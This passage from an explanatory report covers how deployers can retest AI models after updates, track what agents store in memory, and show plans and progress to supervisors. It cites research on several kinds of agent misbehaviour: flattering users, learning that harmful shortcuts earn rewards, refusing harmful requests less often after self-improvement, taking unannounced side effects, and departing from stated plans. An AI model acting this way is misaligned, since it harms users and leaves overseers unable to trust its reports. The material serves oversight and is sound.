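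These were small classifiers of a kind much older than language models, and few developers would deploy a system after 200 examples. More recently, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates of openly available language models on six tests and counted how many correct answers each update lost. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the updates still lost between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the answers that had been correct, corresponding to compatibility scores from 0.97 down to 0.45.

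| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | School mathematics | +35.6 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Short programs | +6.1 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple-choice questions | −0.6 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 0.45 |

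A model's gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many problems it solved before the update but now gets wrong. Gemma improved by more than 35 points in school mathematics and lost few of its earlier correct answers, while Mistral improved by less than 2 points on the harder problems and lost more than half of its earlier correct answers.

The low scores call for some caution because the models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu ran them without a separate reasoning phase. The old Mistral version had solved only 449 of the harder problems that entered the comparison. On the multiple-choice tests, some of the lost answers had probably been lucky guesses. A model that solves nearly everything cannot lose such a large share of its successes, but the ones it loses can still all be in one area, as happened with the hospital's new version.

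Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would identify the lost cases in advance. On multiple-choice questions, the answers that an update broke were largely those the old model was least sure of, but this was much less true in mathematics and programming. Comparing the two versions' internal probabilities helped only on some tasks and updates. A deployer can't rely on any of these signals to find the new failures, so it has to test for them.

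Commercial models show similar losses. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compares models that write Python code, found GPT-4o up to 50 per cent worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Login code held up well across versions, but tasks with a prescribed output format often failed. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, another wrapped its answer in extra data, and several left blank a form that an older model had filled in. A person might barely notice such a change, but in an agent, the next program may be unable to read the output.

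Direct measurements on agents are scarcer. Sheng and Lu leave the study of changes to an agent's instructions and surrounding software for future work. An agent takes many steps, any of which may go differently after an update, so scores from single questions probably understate how much its behaviour can change, by an amount those scores can't measure.

### What people notice, and what an announcement does to trust

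Supervisors may not notice a new model unless they are told about it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes in a facial recognition system for portraits from the American Civil War. Each of 252 participants searched for matches to eight photos and, after every search but the first, judged whether the system was still using the same model. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases where the model had changed, but also in more than half of cases where it had not.

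The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and participants could see these counts when they made their comparison. But most searches used a different photo, so participants could easily attribute a difference in results to the photo. A clerk has the same difficulty because no two weeks of invoices are identical.

The participants also gained little from the better model. The new model alone found 76 per cent of the correct matches, compared with 54 per cent for the old one. People working with it identified 63 per cent of the correct matches in their search results, compared with 56 per cent before, and their positive identifications were no more likely to be correct.

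Announcing an update without describing it creates a different problem. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged an AI's identifications of shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at first, then 20 per cent, then 80 per cent again. Before the final phase, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better or a message that the model had been updated, while others read nothing.

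Trust across all conditions combined fell during the bad phase, and the update message restored it best. Participants who read that message ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although its accuracy had only returned to its original level. The message was misleading for someone who has to decide which outputs to check, because it raised trust without giving any evidence of what had improved. The trust ratings came from short sessions with 30 people in each condition for each task, so the effect may fade with experience.

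Pareek and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer about an obscure animal after it had correctly named a familiar one. Similarly, if an updated model handles domestic invoices well, which a clerk can easily verify, she may start to trust it on customs documents that she can't judge.

The explanations an AI gives after an update can affect how much people trust it. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), participants used advice from an AI to decide whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. Halfway through, the researchers announced an update. The updated versions all gave the same recommendations and differed only in the reasons they displayed. Participants noticed the new reasons, but this did not reliably change how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where they had some knowledge of their own,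 their stated trust rose or fell depending on how well the reasons matched what they already believed.

The loan result is a reason not to judge a new version by whether supervisors say they trust it. An earlier study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), likewise detected no effect on trust when a system's accuracy changed.

People who know that a model was updated, but not how the update affects it, will form their own ideas about what changed. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who could switch between the old and new models for two weeks. The users knew which model was which but had no description of the differences. One believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Another suspected the new model had begun to read text in the pictures. They preferred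 the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19, and they disagreed about which was better at faces.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A well-known update to ChatGPT went wrong in both its testing and its announcement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two reviews of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

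The longer review explains that OpenAI's standard tests looked good and that users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that several changes to the training had probably combined to cause the problem, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

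OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update badly. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes were not detailed enough. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI could have warned of sycophancy only if it had tested for it or passed on the testers' unease, so better release notes alone would not have solved the problem. Favourable ratings could not replace either, since a flattering answer is likely to please the person who rates it.

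### Retesting before anyone writes the notice

The deployer has to find the new failures before it can describe them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases that covers the most important work and every failure seen so far. The deployer runs the whole set whenever the model, its instructions or its main documents change, and then accepts the new version or returns to the old one. The deployer checks whether the new version breaks a requirement that the old one met, so the outputs need not match word for word.

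*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also proposes retesting after a change to an agent's tools. In November 2026, the technology managers in Murphy's *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (2026) included retesting among their demands.

*Chronicle* (2026) gives several reasons why a second run of an agent rarely follows the same path as the first. Language models can produce different outputs even at settings meant to prevent variation, and the data that the agent's tools read may have changed. If the wholesaler reruns an invoice from March, the accounts may now show it as paid, and the agent will rightly do something else. The test therefore needs a copy of the accounts as they stood in March.

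Test results can also differ by chance, even when the model has not changed. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function written by Claude that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests that the provider made an unannounced change. With one run on each day, ordinary variation could explain the difference equally well. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore counts a decline as a regression only if it is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce.

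The strength of a clean result also depends on the number of documents tested. If the new version handles 40 documents of one type without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The wholesaler would need to test about 300 documents of that type without an error to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, which was the clerk's threshold for accepting documents unchecked. It can find a large new failure with far fewer documents.

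Suppose the wholesaler runs both versions on 300 old documents of each of three types. With the new version, the number of documents handled wrongly falls from 138 to 0 for foreign credit notes, rises from 0 to 72 for partial deliveries and stays at 0 for ordinary domestic invoices. The compatibility score is 0.76 for partial deliveries and 1.00 for the other two types. The clerk doesn't need the scores, but the wholesaler can use them to decide which change to tell her about first.

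Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. *AgentAssay* gives the example of a customer-support agent that sends 93 per cent of requests to the right department on Monday and 71 per cent on Wednesday, after the provider has replaced the model. The team finds out from customers' complaints. A deployer can catch such a drop sooner by running part of its test set on a schedule, even when nobody has reported a change.

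### What a good change notice contains

The notice turns the retest into something a supervisor can act on. The clerk's might read as follows.

| Part | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| New failures | When a supplier has delivered only part of an order, the agent often schedules payment for the whole order. Open every partial delivery before approving it. |
| Retest results | Partial deliveries: 72 of 300 wrong, previously none. Foreign credit notes: none of 300 wrong, previously 138. You no longer need to open every foreign credit note. |
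| Affected tasks | Matching invoices with delivery notes, and reading credit notes. We have not retested the agent's emails to suppliers. |
| Start date | Monday 13 April, 7 a.m. The old version prepared all payments already in the queue at that time. |
| Way back | Until 8 May, the IT desk can restore the old version within an hour. This will not recall payments already sent to the bank. |

The new failures come first because they require the clerk to change what she does that morning. She also needs to hear about the improvement, or she will keep opening some 40 credit notes a week unnecessarily, on top of the partial deliveries. If she read only "improved accuracy", she would not know which check she can drop, and she might trust all of the agent's work more.

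The retest results let the clerk judge how well supported the advice is. They should give the number of documents as well as the error rate, because "no errors" in 10 documents would not justify dropping a check. The list of affected tasks should include anything the deployer has not tested. Otherwise, if the list leaves out the emails, she may assume that nothing has changed there.

With an exact start date, she knows which version prepared each payment. If a wrong payment turns up in May, the date also helps the developer trace the fault. If a deployer introduces the new version gradually, each item in the queue should show which version prepared it.

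This design is based mostly on inference. The experiments on trust tested bare announcements or changed explanations, and none compared this kind of notice with a vague one among people who supervise agents at work. The closest evidence comes from a study using a simple game. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) found that side-by-side demonstrations of an old and a new agent helped people recognise harmful updates.

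A business can return to the old model for only some requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with the tenth of requests that looked most likely to suffer from an update. In the three examples they report, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, stayed the same and rose by 1.8 points. The results were mixed because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The wholesaler has a more dependable rule, because its retest shows which type of document suffers. It can use the old version for partial deliveries and the new one for everything else, as long as the developer keeps the old version available.

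## Showing what an agent has learned in use

A developer can send a change notice when it replaces a model, but nobody sends one when an agent writes its own rule, as the invoice agent did about the haulier. To supervise such an agent, the clerk needs to know what it has stored, how that affects its work and how to reverse it. How easily the clerk can do this depends largely on where the agent stores what it has learned.

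### Where an agent stores what it learns

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe adaptation with a short formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for everything in the agent that can change, τ for the record of the task it has just done, and r for the feedback on that task. The function f turns these into the changed agent, θ′. In the accounts department, r may be just a click on "approve".

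The researchers divide θ into the language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the order of steps and how cooperating agents divide the work). A supervisor's options differ greatly across these four parts.

| Where the change is stored | Example | What the clerk can inspect | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) | The developer trains the model further on a year of her corrections. | Only the resulting behaviour, on test documents | Nothing herself. The developer can restore an earlier copy, which also removes anything useful learned since. |
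| Written memory and standing instructions | "This haulier does not need a delivery note." | The sentence, if the software displays it | The sentence, but not the payments already made because of it |
| Saved skills, tools and workflows | The agent writes a script that reads one supplier's price lists. | The code, if she can read it, or else a description and trial results | The script, by disabling it or restoring an earlier version. Other scripts may depend on it. |

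The model receives both people's standing instructions and the agent's own memory entries as text, so the agent may follow its own guess as if the company had ordered it. A single correction could also be kept in any of three ways. If the clerk changes a wrong exchange rate, the agent might make a note of it or write a conversion script, and the developer might later use the correction for training. The clerk can't tell from the payment queue which of these happened.

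### How one wrong memory entry spreads

Suppose the haulier, Carter Haulage, sends four invoices without delivery notes in early March because its scanner is broken. The clerk phones the warehouse, confirms that the goods have arrived and approves all four. The agent has no access to her phone calls, so on 13 March it infers from the approvals that Carter Haulage doesn't need delivery notes, and stores this as entry 41.

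Carter repairs the scanner a week later, but the entry stays. In April the agent schedules a payment for a load of roof tiles that never arrived. The queue shows no warning, and the clerk lets the payment through. The agent also periodically reviews its finished work for patterns. It finds a run of payments to Carter that had no delivery notes and drew no complaints, so it stores a broader rule, entry 58, that transport firms don't need delivery notes. In May the clerk discovers that the tiles are missing and deletes entry 41, but entry 58 remains, so the agent keeps paying six other transport firms without checking that anything arrived.

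A record attached to entry 41 could have stopped this in March.

| Part of the record | Entry 41, as it stands in May |
|---|---|
| What the agent learned | Carter Haulage invoices do not need a delivery note. |
| From which event | The clerk approved four such invoices between 3 and 12 March. The agent has no reason on file for the approvals. |
| Where it applies | All Carter Haulage invoices, with no end date. The agent has used it for nine payments. |
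| Who accepted it | Nobody. The agent stored it automatically on 13 March. |
| How to remove it | Delete entry 41. Then check the nine payments and entry 58, which the agent derived from them. |

If the clerk had seen the event and the missing end date in March, she would have remembered the scanner and known that the exception was temporary. The line about acceptance matters because she had approved four payments but had never been asked to approve a rule. A deployer can require the agent to propose such an entry and wait for someone to confirm it. The clerk could then have limited the exception to invoices dated before 20 March.

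### Why deleting the entry may not be enough

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call the step from entry 41 to entry 58 "error reproduction". The agent acts on a wrong rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives a new rule with the same error from that record. Deleting the original rule changes neither the record nor the new rule.

To trace such descendants, the researchers attach identifiers to each task's record, showing which stored rules were available to the agent at the time. The identifiers remain after someone deletes a rule. The wholesaler could use them to find the nine payments and entry 58. They show only that a rule was available, so someone still has to judge whether it made a difference.

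Wang and colleagues also compared memory designs for agents doing simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They used three language models and let the agents add to their memories over ten rounds. Agents that kept only records of past tasks succeeded in 53.5 per cent of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0 per cent for those that kept only rules derived from such records and 49.3 per cent for those that kept both. The best design succeeded in 59.9 per cent. It kept the records, derived fresh guidance from them when a task called for it, and then discarded that guidance.

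In a more direct comparison, discarding the guidance beat storing it in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. Discarding the guidance also leaves supervisors without a list of standing rules to read, so the software would have to log the temporary guidance with each task.

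An error can remain in an agent's memory after it has faded from the agent's answers. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement at the third turn of 15-turn conversations and compared them with versions that had a correct statement instead. With one of their two models, the planted error raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 percentage points at the next turn, but by only 4 points after 12 turns. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to direct questions about the fact. A clerk who wants to know whether the agent still holds a false belief should therefore ask about it directly or look in the memory, because a few correct invoices in a row are weak evidence that the error is gone.

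The researchers then tested three repairs. Correcting only the conversation removed 27.5 per cent of the remaining effect, correcting only the memory removed 70.2 per cent, and correcting both removed 98.3 per cent. When the clerk deletes entry 41, she should therefore also restart any task in which the agent has already relied on it. The models were small. The analysis also left out conversations in which the false statement did not enter memory, so the results show the effects of stored errors but not how often agents store them.

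Whether the error lasted also depended on the form of the memory. It gradually dropped out when the software kept rewriting a running summary, but stayed when the software stored each exchange as a separate entry. Separate entries may still suit a supervisor better, because she can find and delete one without changing the rest.

Wrong entries can also make wrong answers look well supported. In tests with one model, *MemDoctor* (2026) found that the agent quoted the distorted record in 97 per cent of the wrong answers that followed from it. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. This is a reason to keep source documents available to the agent. If the clerk had noted the phone call to the warehouse on each invoice, the agent would have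 had evidence to weigh against its rule.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Anyone who knew about the scanner could see that entry 41 was wrong. Shao and colleagues found that an agent can also become less safe when nothing it has stored looks wrong. They let a programming agent work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and store the strategies it had found useful. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4 per cent afterwards, with the strategies available. The share of requests that succeeded in producing harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The agent's weights had not changed, and a supervisor reading its memory would have found advice about fixing bugs.

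The decline can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service exchanges, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests after every ten exchanges. Its behaviour was stable until the sixtieth exchange, when it collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single simulated run with few test requests, but it suggests that a supervisor who checks an agent every few months could miss the event that changed it.

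In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. When given these histories as memories, seven leading 2025 models acted against the interests of the customer or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. They never did so without the memories. Telling them to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the figure to 51.4 per cent. The histories were designed to encourage this behaviour, so these percentages don't predict how often agents act this way at work.

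A tool that an agent saves from a harmless task can also be dangerous in a later one. Eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks that carried this risk, and on average 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The code was not faulty for its original purpose, but a record stating that the tool was written for customer data could have warned a supervisor.

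Changes to an agent's weights or workflow give supervisors even less to read. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. An extra round of safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. In another experiment, software optimised an agent's workflow for programming and settled on making three attempts and selecting the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the new workflow looked harmless. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, including malicious ones.

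These were experimental systems, most of them built to improve themselves with little supervision, and newer models may decline less. But the researchers detected every one of these declines by repeating a fixed test. Deployers should do the same as an agent accumulates memories and tools, and their tests should include requests the agent ought to refuse.

### Showing old and new behaviour side by side

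A test can show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but a supervisor still has to decide whether the change is welcome. Seeing the agent's results may do little to change her beliefs about it. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether an AI system had been right and then estimated how reliable it would be in future. The estimate stayed the same in 67.3 per cent of cases, and was more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. The figure probably overstates how often beliefs stayed the same, because some people may have changed their minds slightly but reported the same round number.

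Solomon and colleagues tested a more direct method of showing people the old and new versions of an agent at work. Their 280 online participants trained an agent that moves around a grid, collects coloured balls and avoids lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. From a small set of ready-made agents, the software then proposed the one that best matched all the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, and divided them into four groups.

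| Group | What participants saw after each update | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Same situation | Both versions on the board where the participant had made the corrections | 62 |
| Random situation | Both versions on a board drawn at random from 18 | 76 |
| Greatest contrast | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

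Participants who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the update. In the notice-only group, the software adopted it automatically. Only 65 per cent of the updates in that group improved the agent's average score across all 18 boards, so people would often have been wrong to assume that their feedback had helped.

The greatest-contrast group was the most accurate at choosing the version with the better average score. The difference was largest for harmful updates, which this group judged correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the original situation. This is probably because the software chose each update for its agreement with the participant's corrections. On the board where the participant made those corrections, even a harmful update could look like an improvement.

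When an update improved play on the original board, however, 89.8 per cent of the same-situation group recognised the improvement, compared with 77.7 per cent of the greatest-contrast group. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the two displays. The clerk could see that the agent now handles the invoice she corrected, and then see the invoices on which its behaviour has changed most.

Average satisfaction ratings were 4.98 for the same situation, 4.90 for the greatest contrast and 4.61 for a random situation, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants found the same situation better at showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A deployer that asked supervisors which display they liked could easily pick the one that hides harmful changes.

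After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a bonus. Agents in the greatest-contrast group were better, scoring 9.77 on average, against 8.11 in the notice-only group. People in the greatest-contrast group also let the agent play most often, though the difference was statistically clear only against the random-situation group. The greatest-contrast group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves, which is a sign of calibrated reliance.

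The participants were lay people playing a simple game, and experienced supervisors might judge changes differently. A bigger obstacle is that the researchers relied on knowing exactly what every action was worth. This let them calculate both versions' scores and find the most revealing board by picking the largest difference. The wholesaler has no rule for calculating the right treatment of every invoice, and if it had one, it would have little need for the clerk to check them.

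It can compare actions instead. Suppose it reruns 3,000 old invoices with and without entry 58, using copies of the accounts from the time, and the agent treats 38 of them differently. All 38 come from hauliers other than Carter, and in each case the agent no longer asks for a delivery note. Three or four examples are enough for the clerk to see that the agent now applies the rule to hauliers other than Carter. Solomon and colleagues mention earlier work that similarly chose demonstrations based on disagreement between agents, but their own experiment did not test this version. The clerk also still has to judge which treatment is right, because the list only shows where they differ.

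### Agreeing in advance what an agent may learn

An active agent may produce many of these records and comparisons, and someone has to review them. Organisations can reduce the work by deciding beforehand which changes need no individual approval. Medical-device regulation in the United States has a developed system for this. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. However, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

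The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) states that a plan for an AI device should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA first issued the final guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, such as improving measured performance or performance for a defined group of patients. The manufacturer states how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply everywhere or only locally. A change that is not in the plan, or that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

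A change plan authorised by the FDA can cover a device that keeps learning after its release. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance calls this "continuous learning" when software makes the changes automatically. Healthcare Dive reported that, under this edition, changes may also differ between clinics or patients, and the device's labelling should tell users that it has an authorised plan. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it lets the FDA require a notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

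No regulator asks the wholesaler for a plan, but it could write one for the invoice agent with the same parts.

| Part of the plan | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The agent may store where a supplier prints its invoice number and total. A person must confirm any entry that removes a check. The agent may never store new bank details. |
| Method | Before a permitted entry takes effect, the software reruns 300 old invoices. It rejects the entry if any field that the agent used to read correctly is now wrong. |
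| Impact | A misread invoice number delays a payment. Once a month, the IT department tests all stored entries together, because entries that are harmless alone may cause errors in combination. |

Under this plan, the agent could have learned Carter's invoice layout without consulting anyone, but the delivery-note rule would have gone to the clerk. The plan would work less well against the kind of decline Shao and colleagues found, because the programming agent's repair strategies would have fitted any reasonable description of permitted learning. Only a test with harmful requests revealed their effect, so acceptance tests have to cover behaviour that the entry is not supposed to affect.

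Listing permitted changes is also harder for an agent than for most medical devices. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan has a fixed task and a measurable error rate, whereas an agent can write almost anything into its memory. The FDA's 2024 edition notes that most of the plans the agency had reviewed were for devices using machine learning, and that edition tailors much of its advice to them. The agency is still working out its approach to generative AI, the technology behind most current agents. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

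## Showing plans and progress while the agent works

A change plan limits what an agent may learn over months. The clerk also needs to know what the agent is doing with the invoices in the queue, early enough to correct it. Agent software often displays a plan before the work starts and a running list of steps during it. Passi and Singh consider supervising an agent this way harder than checking finished work, because the supervisor must interpret the same dense records while the agent keeps acting and revising its plan. Research on what such a display should contain began with military robots, years before language-model agents.

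### The transparency model, level by level

Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. The model lists what an agent must display to support each part of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) explains the model and reviews experiments based on it.

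Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, plans and actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes it expects, the chance of success or failure, and its uncertainty about these predictions. A designer can choose the levels independently, although most of the experiments added them one at a time.

Suppose a supplier called Brandt invoices the wholesaler for 48 pallets of insulation board at €150 each, but the delivery notes on file cover only 40. The invoice agent could show the clerk three messages.

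| Level | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Checking Brandt's invoice against the delivery notes. Next: schedule €6,000 for Friday and email Brandt about the difference. |
| 2. Reasoning | The invoice lists 48 pallets and the delivery notes list 40. Company rules allow payment only for goods received. |
| 3. Expected outcomes and uncertainty | Brandt will probably accept part payment. If not, we lose the €144 discount for prompt payment. The warehouse has scanned no delivery notes since Tuesday, so one may be missing. |

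The clerk saw a second Brandt lorry in the yard this morning. In the level 1 message, the €6,000 looks like any other payment. The level 2 message mentions the eight missing pallets, which she can connect with the lorry. The level 3 message adds what a mistake would cost and where the records may be incomplete, though that warning is useful only if the agent's statements of doubt are reliable.

In the original model, information flows only from the agent to the person. In Chen and colleagues' two-way version from 2018, the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations with the agent, and both keep track of who is responsible for what. The levels now also influence one another. A new plan changes which constraints matter and what the agent should expect, and an outcome that differs from the prediction should make the agent plan again.

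With a two-way display, the clerk could tell the agent that the other eight pallets have arrived. The agent would then show a revised plan to pay €7,200 and the reason for it. It should also show whether it will apply her correction only to this invoice, so that she doesn't create another standing rule by accident.

Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe the person as the senior partner, with more authority than the agent. In their example, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can either tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then judge its new plan, or propose sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences. Chen and colleagues left two-way communication to be tested in future experiments.

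### Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known test of the original model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students defended a simulated military base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. In three of the eight missions with each display, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

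The students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels. Their trust in the agent also rose with each level, but their workload and response times did not.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a modified display and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Chen and colleagues also review an experiment with a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, and two with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes for a convoy. The table includes the first RoboLeader experiment.

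| Experiment | Displays compared | Best results | Cost of the fuller displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Level 1; levels 1–2; levels 1–3 with uncertainty | All three levels | None found |
| Stowers and colleagues | Levels 1–2; levels 1–3; levels 1–3 with uncertainty | All three levels with uncertainty | Slower responses |
| Robotic mule | Level 1; levels 1–2; levels 1–3; levels 1–3 with uncertainty | Levels 1–3, with no further gain from uncertainty | No extra workload |
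| RoboLeader | No reason; a reason; a reason and the age of the information | A reason alone | Poorer decisions when the age was included |

In the mule experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. They could explain its actions better when the display showed levels 1 to 3 than when it showed only levels 1 and 2, but the choice of display accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their answers.

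Participants chose better routes, and followed RoboLeader's advice less complacently, when the agent gave a reason such as "Dense fog ahead". When it added that the information was an hour old, participants did about as badly as those who received no reason, and they reported more trust in the agent than those who saw the reason alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that people found the time hard to interpret. After an hour, the fog might have cleared or might still be there.

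In the second RoboLeader experiment, participants also had information about both routes. This time the reasons harmed people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

Mercado and colleagues' set-up suited transparency because the agent's errors conflicted with information from outside the agent. Students who could see the agent's reasoning could check it against the commander's intent, just as the clerk could check the delivery notes against the lorry in the yard. The agent's reasoning is much less useful to a supervisor who has no independent knowledge to check it against.

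Barnes and colleagues point out as another limit that no decision in these experiments depended on earlier ones. The results therefore apply more directly to approving a single plan than to following an agent through hours of connected work.

### Five questions during a task

Language-model agents take many kinds of action, and their supervisors may need to know more than the reasons for a plan. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues list five questions an agent should help its user answer. They drew these from earlier research and their own experience building agents, and did not test whether answering them improves supervision.

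| Question | An answer the clerk could use |
|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | It can read scanned delivery notes but not the warehouse's emails. |
| What is it about to do? | Schedule €6,000 for Brandt. The bank will send it on Friday. |
| What is it doing now? | Looking for a second delivery note. It has searched two of three folders. |
| Did it cause any side effects? | It changed Brandt's postal address in the supplier records to match the invoice. |
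| Did it achieve the goal? | It scheduled the payment, but Brandt has not answered the email. |

A briefing before work begins can't fully answer the first question, because an agent's abilities may vary from step to step. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a public dataset about leaves, but it plotted simulated data. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used for this task had no internet access. A user who knew only that ChatGPT can browse would have expected real data.

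The agent should answer the second question before it does anything costly or irreversible, while the user can still object. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving more detail about steps that would surprise the user than about steps the user expects. The third question matters when conditions change after the user has approved a plan. For example, a shopping agent may find that the cheapest shop cannot deliver until next month.

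The transparency model has no separate level for side effects. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because that lowers the fare. The user could see the plan, the reason for choosing the flight and the expected price without learning about the card. Answering the fifth question requires evidence that the work succeeded, which an agent's own report may not provide.

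An agent that explains every detail of every step can cause users to miss important updates. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a company's social media and notifies the user of each draft, schedule change and trend. The user receives dozens of these notifications and overlooks one about a post that the agent has moved to the same time as a sensitive industry event. The post causes a backlash.

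### Plans the agent abandons and logs nobody can read

A plan on the screen can mislead a supervisor about the agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with execution logs in 2,646 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, the agents did not carry out 27.7 per cent of the planned steps.

This is a rough estimate. The language model that extracted the plans added some steps that the agents had not stated, which would tend to raise the figure. But the researchers sorted all steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would still appear to have followed its plan.

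The developer was no more likely to change the agent's code later if the agent had departed from its plan. The clerk therefore shouldn't treat every departure as an error, but she also can't use the plan as a record of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend displaying the plan beside the log and marking both planned steps that have no matching action and actions that were not in the plan. If the agent planned to search three folders for delivery notes but searched only two, the clerk could see which one it had skipped.

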